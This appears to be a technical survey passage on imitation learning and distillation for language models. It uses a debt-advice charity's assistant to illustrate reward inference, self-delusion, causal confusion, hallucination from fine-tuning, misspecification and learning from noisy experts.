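All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption because people make systematic mistakes. Suppose the adviser leaves out a check on the client's benefits in a fifth of her letters. If she does this deliberately, perhaps to keep some letters short, the assistant should do the same, but if she forgets, she would want the assistant to include the check every time.

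Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, r, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, r) fits the person if p(r) equals their actual policy.

1. Assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Watching her for longer adds nothing.
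2. Any reward function fits the policy if it comes with a suitable planner. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.
3. At least three degenerate explanations therefore fit. The person may want nothing and simply follow the policy. She may get a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and pursue that reward rationally. Or she may have the negative of that reward and be anti-rational, so that she always takes the action with the lowest reward.
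4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove these three. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Since running the planner on the reward yields the policy, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so they are all close to the minimum.
5. The true explanation has a twin of almost equal length, with the sign of the reward reversed and the planner reversed to match. Simplicity can't distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.
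6. The true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each decision.

Steps 2 and 3 follow directly from the definitions. Steps 4 and 5 hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though one could invent a language that gives the true pair a one-character name. Step 6 is a conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals revise their view of what is rational when someone argues with them. If so, a judgement about someone's biases contains information that that person's policy does not.

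The problem does not depend entirely on step 6, which gives a learner that prefers simplicity a reason to choose a wrong explanation. Even if step 6 is false, the twin in step 5 remains, and the learner still has no reason to choose the right explanation. The resulting loss could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function would leave it with at least half of the worst possible regret.

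### How far extra assumptions help

People work out each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A machine can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but a designer can supply them. The practical question is whether designers can make them accurate enough.

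Even the crude assumption that the adviser is more likely to take an action the better it is rules out both the anti-rational twin and the explanation that she wants nothing. But this assumption treats mistakes as random, so it fails when they are habitual. If she habitually leaves the benefits check out of nearly every letter to a self-employed client, the observer will conclude that she considers it worthless there. Researchers have responded by modelling particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data as a separate step, but according to Skalse and Abate they met significant practical difficulties.

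The charity may settle the matter faster by asking the adviser why she left out the check. Her answer, "I forgot", is useful only if we assume that she knows her own reasons and reports them honestly, which seems safe enough here. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's statements about their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions, but that is more of a problem for broad questions about values than for a missed benefits check.

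They also consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. She makes the same choice either way, but uses a different algorithm. An observer who could read the algorithm could tell which goal she has if he also knew what its internal variables stood for.

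Pretrained language models probably make this reply stronger than it was in 2017. Their training text is full of remarks about what people want and where they have gone wrong, so the models may already contain much of the complicated information in step 6. Designers would still have to decide that those remarks are a good guide to people's real interests, which is also a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

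The harder problem is how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The experiments they review gave mixed results. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic. The adviser might never mention a free legal clinic because she thinks it has closed, and an observer who assumes she knew it was open would infer that she disapproves of it. Preference learning has the same difficulty. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that RLHF assumes people's ratings reflect the true reward apart from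 a particular kind of random noise.

Armstrong and Mindermann are therefore right that nobody can infer goals from behaviour without assumptions, but this doesn't mean the goals can't be inferred. Absurd explanations are easy to exclude. Plausible ones are harder to tell apart, such as whether the adviser forgot the check or thought it unnecessary, and a general assumption about rationality is least reliable in these cases.

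### Matching the expert without finding her reward

The charity may not need to know the adviser's reward if it only wants an assistant that does as well as she does on her usual questions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole reply as one action. In the simplest version of the problem, an unknown rule marks each reply as right or wrong. A question may have a huge number of right replies, and the expert supplies one.

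Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumed that the expert's policy belongs to a limited class, Π. Joshi and colleagues call this a demonstrator-class assumption and replace it with a reward-class assumption, under which the true marking rule belongs to a known class of rules, ℛ, and the expert can choose among correct replies however she likes. There is then no need to model whether the adviser writes "Dear Ms Jones" or "Hello", as long as both are correct under the marking rule.

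For an expert who is always right, Joshi and colleagues prove that the new assumption is strictly weaker. Any class of policies can be turned into a class of rules that is no larger, in which each rule accepts exactly the replies that one policy might give. The reverse doesn't work, because if ℛ contains only a rule that accepts every reply, an assistant can score perfectly with no demonstrations yet may be unable to copy a particular expert. With 2,000 equally likely questions, two possible replies to each and 1,000 demonstrations, at least half of the questions never come up in the demonstrations, and the assistant can only guess how the expert would have answered them.

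Under the weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail completely. Joshi and colleagues construct a case with one question and two rules. In a version with illustrative numbers, rule 1 accepts the adviser's standard reply and 99 others. Rule 2, the true one, accepts the standard reply and 100 others that rule 1 rejects. The adviser always sends the standard reply. The learner chooses between two policies, one for each rule, and each policy picks at random from the replies its rule accepts.

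| | Chance of the standard reply | Share of replies that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy based on rule 1 | 1/100 | 1% |
| Policy based on rule 2 | 1/101 | 100% |

Maximum likelihood chooses the policy based on rule 1 because that policy gives the adviser's reply a slightly higher probability. More data strengthens the error. After 1,000 letters, that policy is about 21,000 times as likely as the other to have produced the adviser's replies.

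This failure arises because neither policy matches the adviser, who never picks at random. Joshi and colleagues therefore also consider a much larger set of candidates, which contains every policy whose replies are all right under some rule in ℛ. Suppose a strict rule accepts only cautious replies, a lax rule accepts both cautious and bold ones, and the strict rule is true. Every demonstration is then cautious, so both rules fit. A policy fits best if it copies the cautious reply to each question in the file, but the likelihood doesn't depend on its replies to other questions, so a policy that answers every new question boldly fits as well as any. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, that policy is right at most 1% of the time.

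Ordinary SFT is not this bad, because what a network learns from one question affects its answers to others. The constructions are evidence about the training objective rather than about how often real assistants fail. If we know only that the true rule lies in ℛ, a perfect fit to the demonstrations does not guarantee right answers.

### A learner that hedges between rules

Joshi and colleagues' own method gives every rule in ℛ a weight, starting at 1. It then does the following for each question.

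1. For every possible reply, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept it. It gives the reply with the highest total.
2. The expert gives her reply.
3. The learner sets the weight of every rule that rejects the expert's reply to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's reply but rejects the learner's own.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its own reply was right, so Step 4 hedges by giving more influence to the rules under which its last reply would have been wrong.

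The proof that this works is short. Doubling adds the weight of the rules that accept only the expert's reply, while step 3 removes at least the weight of the rules that accept only the learner's. The learner's reply had the highest total, so the removal is at least as large as the addition, and the total weight never rises above its starting value of |ℛ|. The true rule never loses weight, because the expert is always right, and it doubles each time the learner makes a real mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |ℛ|. Hence

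M ≤ log₂|ℛ|.

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers. A majority vote among the surviving rules, without doubling, can make nearly half as many mistakes as there are rules.

To build an assistant from n demonstrations, the learner goes through them once and keeps the policy it had at each stage. It answers each new question with the policy from a randomly chosen stage. The expected number of mistakes across all n stages is at most log₂|ℛ|, so the expected error rate is at most log₂|ℛ|/n. With a million rules and 1,000 demonstrations, that is less than 2%. Joshi and colleagues also prove a high-probability bound of the same log|ℛ|/n form, with larger constants. For an imperfect expert, the learner makes smaller adjustments to the weights, and the bound on its regret gains a term proportional to √(Δ · log|ℛ|/n), where Δ is how far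 the expert's replies fall short of the best possible ones on average.

This learner succeeds in both cases where maximum likelihood failed. In the first, both rules accept the adviser's standard reply, so that reply has a total weight of 2 and every other reply has at most 1. The learner sends the standard reply every time and is always right. It does the same with the cautious reply in the other case. The weights never change in either case, so the learner matches the expert perfectly but never identifies the true rule.

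### What the guarantee covers

On new questions from the same source as the file, the assistant does nearly as well as the expert under every rule in ℛ that fits the demonstrations, and therefore under the true rule if ℛ contains it. Cloning's guarantee is not limited to the rules in ℛ. If the charity includes only rules about legal accuracy, the assistant can satisfy them all and still be cruel to clients. The designers therefore have to describe everything that might make a reply good, though they no longer have to describe how the adviser writes.

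The method is also far from practical. A direct implementation stores a weight for every rule and searches over every possible reply. If the rules are the possible settings of a neural network, the number of rules grows exponentially with the network's size. Counting every setting also makes the bound useless at realistic amounts of data, as it did for cloning. It is still an open question which class of rules to use for language models and whether a workable approximation could compete with SFT.

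Even an ideal version would have trouble with new kinds of questions, such as the earlier one about hiding assets from a creditor. Suppose ℛ contains two rules. One accepts whatever advice most improves the client's finances, and the other accepts whatever most improves them within the law. In ordinary debt cases, the best advice is lawful, so the adviser's letters and the assistant's replies satisfy both rules. On the question about hiding assets, the two rules accept opposite replies and have equal weight, so the assistant's choice depends on how it breaks ties. More letters about ordinary debts would not help, but one letter in which the adviser declined to help a client hide assets would eliminate the first rule.

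The limit of log₂|ℛ| mistakes, by contrast, holds for any sequence of questions, even one designed to confuse the learner, as long as the expert answers each question after the learner has tried it. In principle, a few well-placed answers from the adviser could replace many letters, but an assistant trained once on a fixed file and then put on a public website doesn't receive those answers.

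## When the model lacks the expert's knowledge or abilities

The guarantees so far compare the assistant with an adviser who answers the same question from the same information. In practice, she often knows more than the model or can do things it can't. She may have the client's bank statements, remember how much a local trust gives in grants, or work out a repayment schedule that is too hard for a small model. Her letters don't include these advantages, so a model that copies the letters well may write as if it had them.

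### When the model takes its own guess as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and she opens that box. The recordings show which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she was told. In them, she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

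A model can learn these recordings perfectly. If it is then shown the expert opening box 1, it correctly predicts a prize, because her choice reveals what she knew. When the model has to choose a box itself, it opens each one half the time, as she did, and still predicts a prize with certainty, because no recording contains a frog. Half of these predictions are wrong. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

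The error lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the box opened. Then

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ).

The factor P(a | θ) is the evidence that the choice provides. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so her choice settles the matter. The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice is no evidence at all, and the factor has to go. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action that the model itself chose, which gives

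P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

The model should therefore expect a prize half the time.

In longer tasks, the mistaken evidence accumulates. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

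Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays each. In one, the model played the same poor machine 19 times and won only five plays. In another it settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it settled on the best one. When they stopped the model from treating its own choices as evidence, it played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

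The charity's assistant can go wrong in the same way when it writes "you can afford this plan" without seeing the client's bank statements. Suppose the sentence is true of half of all clients, and nothing in their messages shows which half. The assistant writes it to about half of its clients, more or less at random, and then continues as the adviser did after that sentence, perhaps by leaving out advice on emergency help. As a batch, its letters look exactly like the adviser's, yet half of the clients who can't afford the plan get a letter saying they can. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the letter's value depends on a bank balance that isn't in the trajectory the model learned to match.

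More letters of the same kind would not help because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, the bias remains however much data there is and however flexible the model is. Their remedy resembles DAgger, with answers from an expert who knows the hidden fact. A model that could already predict the expert perfectly would gain little from ordinary DAgger but would still need these answers. They left open how to correct the bias with fixed recordings. Once the model opens a different box from the one in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and another recording can't replace it because the prize may have been in a different box.

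The effect is small when the model's input more or less reveals the hidden fact, as when a client describes her income and spending in full. The charity could also change the data it collects, either by attaching the bank statements to each question or by having the adviser answer from the client's message alone. An adviser who had only the message would often ask to see the statements, and the assistant would learn to ask too.

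### Copying the wrong cue

Showing the model more information can also make it imitate the expert less well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) studied models that receive everything the expert saw, but no information about which parts of it caused her actions. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which stops working if someone moves the bowl.

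The misleading cue is often the expert's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose we record a driver's action ten times a second as she waits 30 seconds at a red light and then sets off. Of these 300 actions, 299 repeat the one before. A model that ignores the light and predicts a repeat with probability 299/300 has an average log loss of only 0.02 per action. When it drives, it sets off at a random moment, after 30 seconds on average, whatever the colour of the light.

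More recordings may well correct this copycat. Its loss over a whole wait is 6.7, while a model that uses the light could bring the loss close to zero, so the log loss favours the right cue if training can find it. More data is less likely to help when the wrong cue fits perfectly. Suppose a clerk adds an S to the case number whenever the adviser refers a client to a solicitor, and the charity leaves the case numbers in the training file. The S then predicts every referral. New clients have no S yet, so an assistant that relies on it never refers anyone, and adding more letters marked the same way would not reveal the mistake.

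Most known remedies add information that ordinary demonstrations lack. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), De Haan and colleagues train policies for many possible causal structures, then intervene in the environment to find the right one. They observed causal confusion in natural settings but tested this remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to detect misleading inputs and hide them. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking. The copycat study's method works from fixed demonstrations, but only because it assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue.

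A model can also learn the wrong causes from comparisons between behaviours. *Causal Machine Learning* reports a study of three robot tasks in which this happened to a model that learned a reward function from people's preferences, even with large numbers of comparisons. For the charity, deleting the clerk's S before training would be easier than any of these methods, provided someone notices it.

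### Facts the model does not know

The adviser knows some things that aren't in any document about the client. Suppose she has learned over the years that a local trust gives grants of £400, and the pretrained model has never encountered this fact. Before fine-tuning, the model says "I'm not sure" 70% of the time when asked about the grant. Otherwise it picks at random from ten plausible sums, one of which is right. We can treat each answer as a single action and compare two ways of answering.

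| | Admits doubt 70% of the time | Always names a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "£400" | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Log loss on the adviser's answer | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Share of answers that name a wrong sum | 27% | 90% |

Training can reduce the loss by teaching the model the £400 figure or by teaching it never to admit doubt. Never admitting doubt improves the fit on every letter that contains an unfamiliar fact, whereas memorising £400 helps with only one question. The adviser does admit when she is unsure, but her admissions reflect the gaps in her own knowledge. A model that copied her faithfully would hedge only where she does, so it would sound confident about many things it doesn't know.

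In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on closed-book questions, which it must answer from memory, and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew. As it did learn them, its tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, rose linearly. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the view that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

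Later work has confirmed the main result. In an experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts held out from training peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts in the data, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable, which shows that those facts caused the drop, at least in this setting.

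These two experiments mainly show that learning new facts interferes with old ones, which differs slightly from the habit of asserting things without grounds. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that bears more directly on that habit. It reports a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, its reply imitates the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If the adviser's letters answer such questions with exact sums, the assistant will tend to do the same. The review also reports a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The assistant might then also mention £400 to a client who asks about a different trust.

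Later controlled studies listed in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found the effect outside short questions, in long-form writing (Lin and colleagues, 2024) and in individual claims within instruction data (Wu and colleagues, 2025). The line between known and unknown facts has also become less clear. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning on facts the model has stored only weakly can lead to generic, plausible answers even when the model contains the right one. *Stick to What You Know* also describes work by Calderon and colleagues (2026), who count a fact as known only if the model answers differently worded questions about it consistently. They conclude that the main bottleneck is recalling facts rather than storing them. A charity that sorts its letters by asking the model each question once may therefore sort many of them wrongly.

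More demonstrations can make this failure worse if the new letters are full of obscure local facts. One repair, NOVA, filters out examples that are unfamiliar to the model. Another, SEAL, changes the training objective so that the model can abstain when a question is beyond its knowledge. Lin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues first taught the model the relevant facts through further pretraining. Kang and colleagues' finding suggests having the adviser answer "I would need to check" on exactly the questions the model can't answer. Filtering seems the riskiest of these for a charity, because the letters it removes may be the only ones about rare problems. None of these methods is likely to eliminate hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that a well-calibrated model must still hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain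 classes of facts.

### When the model can't match the expert

A model can have the same information as the expert and still be unable to do what the expert does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, divide the gap between expert and learner into three kinds of error. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the best available policy. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error remains when no available policy matches the expert, and better algorithms, more computation or more demonstrations can't reduce it.

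Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give mostly physical examples. A self-driving car at a junction may not recognise a hand signal that a human driver understands, and a humanoid robot can't move exactly as a person does. A robot might be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Or it might move a peg close to a hole, as the expert did, but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it. In these cases, copying the expert's next move can lead the robot into a position where only the expert would know what to do.

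A small model might likewise open a letter as the adviser does, with "Over the next 34 months you will repay", and then get the sum wrong. It would do better to build a table month by month, which is clumsier but within its abilities. The adviser never writes such a table because she doesn't need one.

Some mismatches between student and expert matter more than others. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* with an example in which each reply is a point on a plane. A reply earns a reward of 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least 0, whatever its horizontal coordinate. The expert's replies scatter around the point (−2, 2), and 97.7% of them earn the reward. Two students' replies have the same scatter as the expert's, but each student is restricted in where it can centre them.

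| | Where the centre can be | Closest centre to the expert | Replies rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | Horizontal coordinate fixed at 0 | (0, 2) | 97.7% |
| Student B | Both coordinates equal | (0, 0) | 50% |

Student A differs from the expert only in a way that doesn't affect the reward, such as phrasing. Student B has to trade one coordinate off against the other. It could have scored 97.7% with its centre at (2, 2), but imitation doesn't lead it there because that point is farther from the expert. Zhang and colleagues calculate this with reverse KL, and forward KL gives the same result here because all the distributions have the same shape and spread.

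The demonstrations don't show which coordinate matters. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that can't avoid every mistake has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. Their method infers a reward and lets the learner practise from selected starting points. When the learner can't match the expert, they recommend adding starting points that the learner could reach on its own, for example from recordings of less skilled robots.

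### When the log loss makes a poor fit worse

Even with misspecification, training might at least find the closest available match to the expert. The log loss often doesn't do so. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the shortfall with a factor C:

D²(chosen model, expert) ≤ C · D²(best available model, expert) + an error that shrinks with more data.

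D² is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole replies, which Foster and colleagues also used. If some available model matches the expert, the first term is zero and C doesn't matter. If none does, C can grow at least in proportion to the horizon H under ordinary next-token training, as Rohatgi and colleagues prove. For example, if the best available model has a D² of 0.0001 and replies are 500 tokens long, training may return a model with a D² of 0.05, leaving out constants. For a reward between 0 and 1, the limits on the loss of quality are the square roots of these values, about 0.01 and 0.22.

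C can even be infinite. If a model gives zero probability to a single phrase in the letters, its log loss is infinite, however good it is otherwise, and training will select a model that is mediocre throughout instead. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the growth with length is probably more relevant to them. That growth also brings back the concern about long tasks, which Foster and colleagues had removed only for models that can represent the expert.

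Rohatgi and colleagues then show that the demonstrations contain enough information to do better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator uses the same demonstrations and keeps C constant whatever the length of the reply. But it requires a difficult optimisation that sets candidate models against one another, which is impractical for large networks. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, C grows at least in proportion to the reply length H.

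For a simplified family of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can substantially improve on this limit, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard to solve. When there are only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed constant. More demonstrations reduce the last term of the inequality but don't improve C or the best available model.

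### Learning from a stronger teacher

Zhang and colleagues identify a further difficulty that arises even when the whole reply is a single action (H = 1), so errors can't compound. Suppose the adviser handles 50 equally common types of question. She usually answers with a calculation that the student model can't perform, but one time in a hundred she uses a simple method instead. The student can use either of two simple methods, only one of which is right for each type of question, and the adviser always picks the right one. The student could therefore answer every question correctly, but her letters rarely show which method it should use.

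With 1,000 letters, the chance that she never shows the simple method for a given type is about 82%. The student has to guess in those cases and is wrong half the time, so its error rate is about 41%. With 10,000 letters, the error rate falls to about 7%. If she always used the simple method, 1,000 letters would reduce it to almost zero.

In general, Zhang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, C_e, as the largest ratio of the best student's probability for a reply to the expert's probability for the same reply. It is 100 in this example. They prove that for any learner working from fixed demonstrations, there are problems on which the expected loss of reward is at least of the order

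min{1, C_e · log|Π| / n}.

More demonstrations fix this failure, but the charity may need about a hundred times as many. If the expert never uses a method the student can follow, C_e is infinite and her letters contain nothing useful about such a method.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* reaches a more favourable result for fixed teacher text. It proves that a student can learn from such text at the best possible rate, measured by closeness to the teacher, if every candidate student's probability of giving a reply is no more than a fixed multiple of the teacher's. The example above breaks this condition, because some candidate students use the wrong simple method and the adviser never does, so the two results don't conflict. Which result better describes a real pair of models depends on how often the teacher writes the way the student can.

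Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They used reinforcement learning to improve models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition problems and a number puzzle. Each improved model then served as the expert for a student, which was a fresh copy of the original model. After SFT on the expert's outputs, the student matched the expert's accuracy on all three tasks, and expert feedback on the student's own outputs added nothing. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' theory, since the student could certainly represent the expert.

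The results were much worse with other teachers. In the school mathematics task, the student fell well short of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. This student also forgot more of its earlier abilities. In the number puzzle, which asks for an expression such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24, a student trained on correct solutions again fell well short, and it did worse on unfamiliar versions of the puzzle.

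Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to misspecification, but their comparison also changes how familiar the expert's text is to the student. The successful experts had the same architecture as their students and had started from the same trained model, so their text was already close to what the students would write. A small model might be able to represent much of a large model's text and still learn it slowly because the style is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues (2025) and Jiang and colleagues (2025), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, suggest that a strong teacher's reasoning may be too compressed for a small student or may rely on steps the student can't perform, which is compatible with either explanation.

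A weaker student doesn't always fall far behind. Zhang and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a teacher with nearly 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, their use of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points and the distributions of their reply lengths by 30%, but their accuracy differed by only about 5.5 points. Most of the mismatch seems to have been harmless, like Student A's. However, competition answers are easy to mark, and a debt client's letter could contain errors that no such test would detect.

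## Expert feedback on the model's own outputs

The adviser's letters don't show how to continue from an opening she would never write, and they rarely show which of a small model's own methods works. An expert who comments on the assistant's own drafts, as in DAgger, can show both. A human adviser may have time for a few hundred such comments, but a teacher model can supply millions, and on-policy distillation uses one for this purpose. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the current version of the model being trained, here called the student.

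### How on-policy distillation works

Sriraman and colleagues take as their baseline a version that Lu and Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025. It works as follows.

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a whole reply, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the reply and reports, for each token, the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text.
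3. Each token receives a score, ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).
4. Training lowers the probability of tokens with a positive score and raises that of tokens with a negative score. Larger scores cause larger changes.
5. The updated student writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a client asks whether to sign a settlement, and the student writes "Yes, sign today".

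| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| sign | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| today | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The teacher would hardly ever open with "Yes", but after that opening it would probably write "sign" too. The scores therefore penalize "Yes" and "today". A single score for the whole reply, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, would not separate the bad words from the harmless ones. However, the update treats the text before each token as fixed, so the score for "Yes" does not count any later errors that the word leads to.

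### What each direction of KL rewards

The sum of these scores, averaged over many replies, is the reverse KL divergence, KL(student‖teacher). The teacher can also give feedback in the forward direction. At each point in the student's reply, the teacher picks its own next token, and the student learns to predict that token with log loss. This method is still on-policy because the student writes the text.

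As with Models A and B earlier, a student too small to copy everything the teacher does tends to lose some of the teacher's good habits under reverse KL and to add some bad ones under forward KL. Reverse KL therefore looks safer for a charity that fears harmful advice more than dull advice.

But reverse KL, in the sampled form above, teaches the student only about words it has tried. If the best opening is one the student uses once in 10,000 replies, the scores can push down its usual openings for a long time before the right one turns up. Forward KL supplies the right opening immediately. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* puts a price on this difference. In the worst case, a learner that sees only the teacher's probability for the sampled token needs more replies by a large factor, which is, up to logarithms, the smallest of three numbers:

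- the number of possible actions,
- the number of candidate students,
- the largest ratio between a student's probability for a reply and the teacher's.

The disadvantage disappears if the learner has access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It also disappears if the learner trains on replies the teacher wrote, because those replies already show what the teacher prefers.

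### An expert who slips

So far, the teacher's own behaviour has been the target. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who sometimes slips, and ask the learner to match how she would act if she never did. At each step, the expert follows her clean policy π* with probability 1 − η and a noise policy ν otherwise:

π_noisy(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s).

They first assume that the learner knows η and ν. It can then add the same noise to every candidate policy and choose the candidate whose noisy version best fits the letters. To bring the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's clean runs and the expert's down to ε, this corrected form of cloning needs a number of demonstrations of the order

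(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log|Π| / ε.

The constant κ describes how the noise relates to the policies and equals 1 when the policies are deterministic. The power of 1 − η is the factor that matters.

| Noise per step | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 24,000 |

The noise is fairly harmless while a typical letter contains at most about one slip, and ruinous when a typical letter contains ten.

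Sriraman and colleagues explain the exponential with a task in which any slip derails the rest of the run. In the charity's terms, one wrong word turns the remainder of a letter into boilerplate. Two candidate assistants agree at every step except the last, so only a letter that reaches the last step without a slip can distinguish them. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, about one letter in 23,000 gets that far, so the charity would need roughly that many letters to see one useful example, whatever algorithm it used. For very small target errors, the proven minimum includes an extra factor of ηκ, so under light noise it is well below what cloning is known to need.

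The figure of 24,000 is a worst case for tasks in which one mistake makes everything after it worthless. Few real letters are like this. A typo in the third line usually leaves the rest of the letter just as instructive, and the adviser can correct a wrong sum in the next paragraph. A long mathematical derivation comes closer to the worst case.

### Why questions about the student's text remove the exponential

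Suppose the student does the writing in the same task. Both candidates handle the first 999 steps correctly, so every run reaches the last step, where the charity can ask the adviser what she would do. Her answer is right more than 99% of the time, so a few questions are enough to decide between the candidates.

The difference lies in what happens to a slip. When the adviser writes the letter, her slip becomes part of the text and affects everything that follows. When she comments on the student's letter, her slip spoils one answer. The next state depends on what the student wrote, so her next answer starts afresh. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the student and the clean expert is at most a constant times

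(1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)²

times the squared distance between their noisy answers on the states the student reaches. With 1% noise, 1/(1 − η)² is about 1.02 at any length.

This result requires that the clean expert's policy be among the candidates and that noise not drown out the expert's rare choices. κ measures how much it does. If the adviser recommends bankruptcy in one letter in a thousand, and noise produces the same recommendation far more often, it is hard to tell from her letters how often she means it. If κ is unbounded, Sriraman and colleagues can still guarantee success with an algorithm called NAIL, but the number of rounds grows with H². This is far slower than exponential growth, but long replies still require many rounds.

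The learner also has to be able to tell noise from intention. When it doesn't know η or ν, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean expert always takes one particular action in each state, that η is at most α, and that the noise never gives more than a share ρ of its probability to any single action. The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − α and each wrong one with probability at most αρ. The right one is therefore the most common answer if

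α(1 + ρ) < 1.

Under this condition, the number of rounds no longer depends on the horizon. Typos easily meet this condition because they are spread over many wrong letters and ρ is small.

The theorems show how to learn from an expert who makes careless errors, but systematic errors remain a problem. An adviser who misremembers a filing deadline gives the same wrong date every time the charity asks. Her noise rate on that question is effectively 1, and asking again only reinforces the mistake. If she sometimes remembers correctly but otherwise always gives the same wrong date, ρ is 1, and she must be right more than half the time for the charity to learn the correct date. Biases that many advisers share are worse, since asking a second adviser wouldn't expose them.

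### Two experiments with noisy teachers

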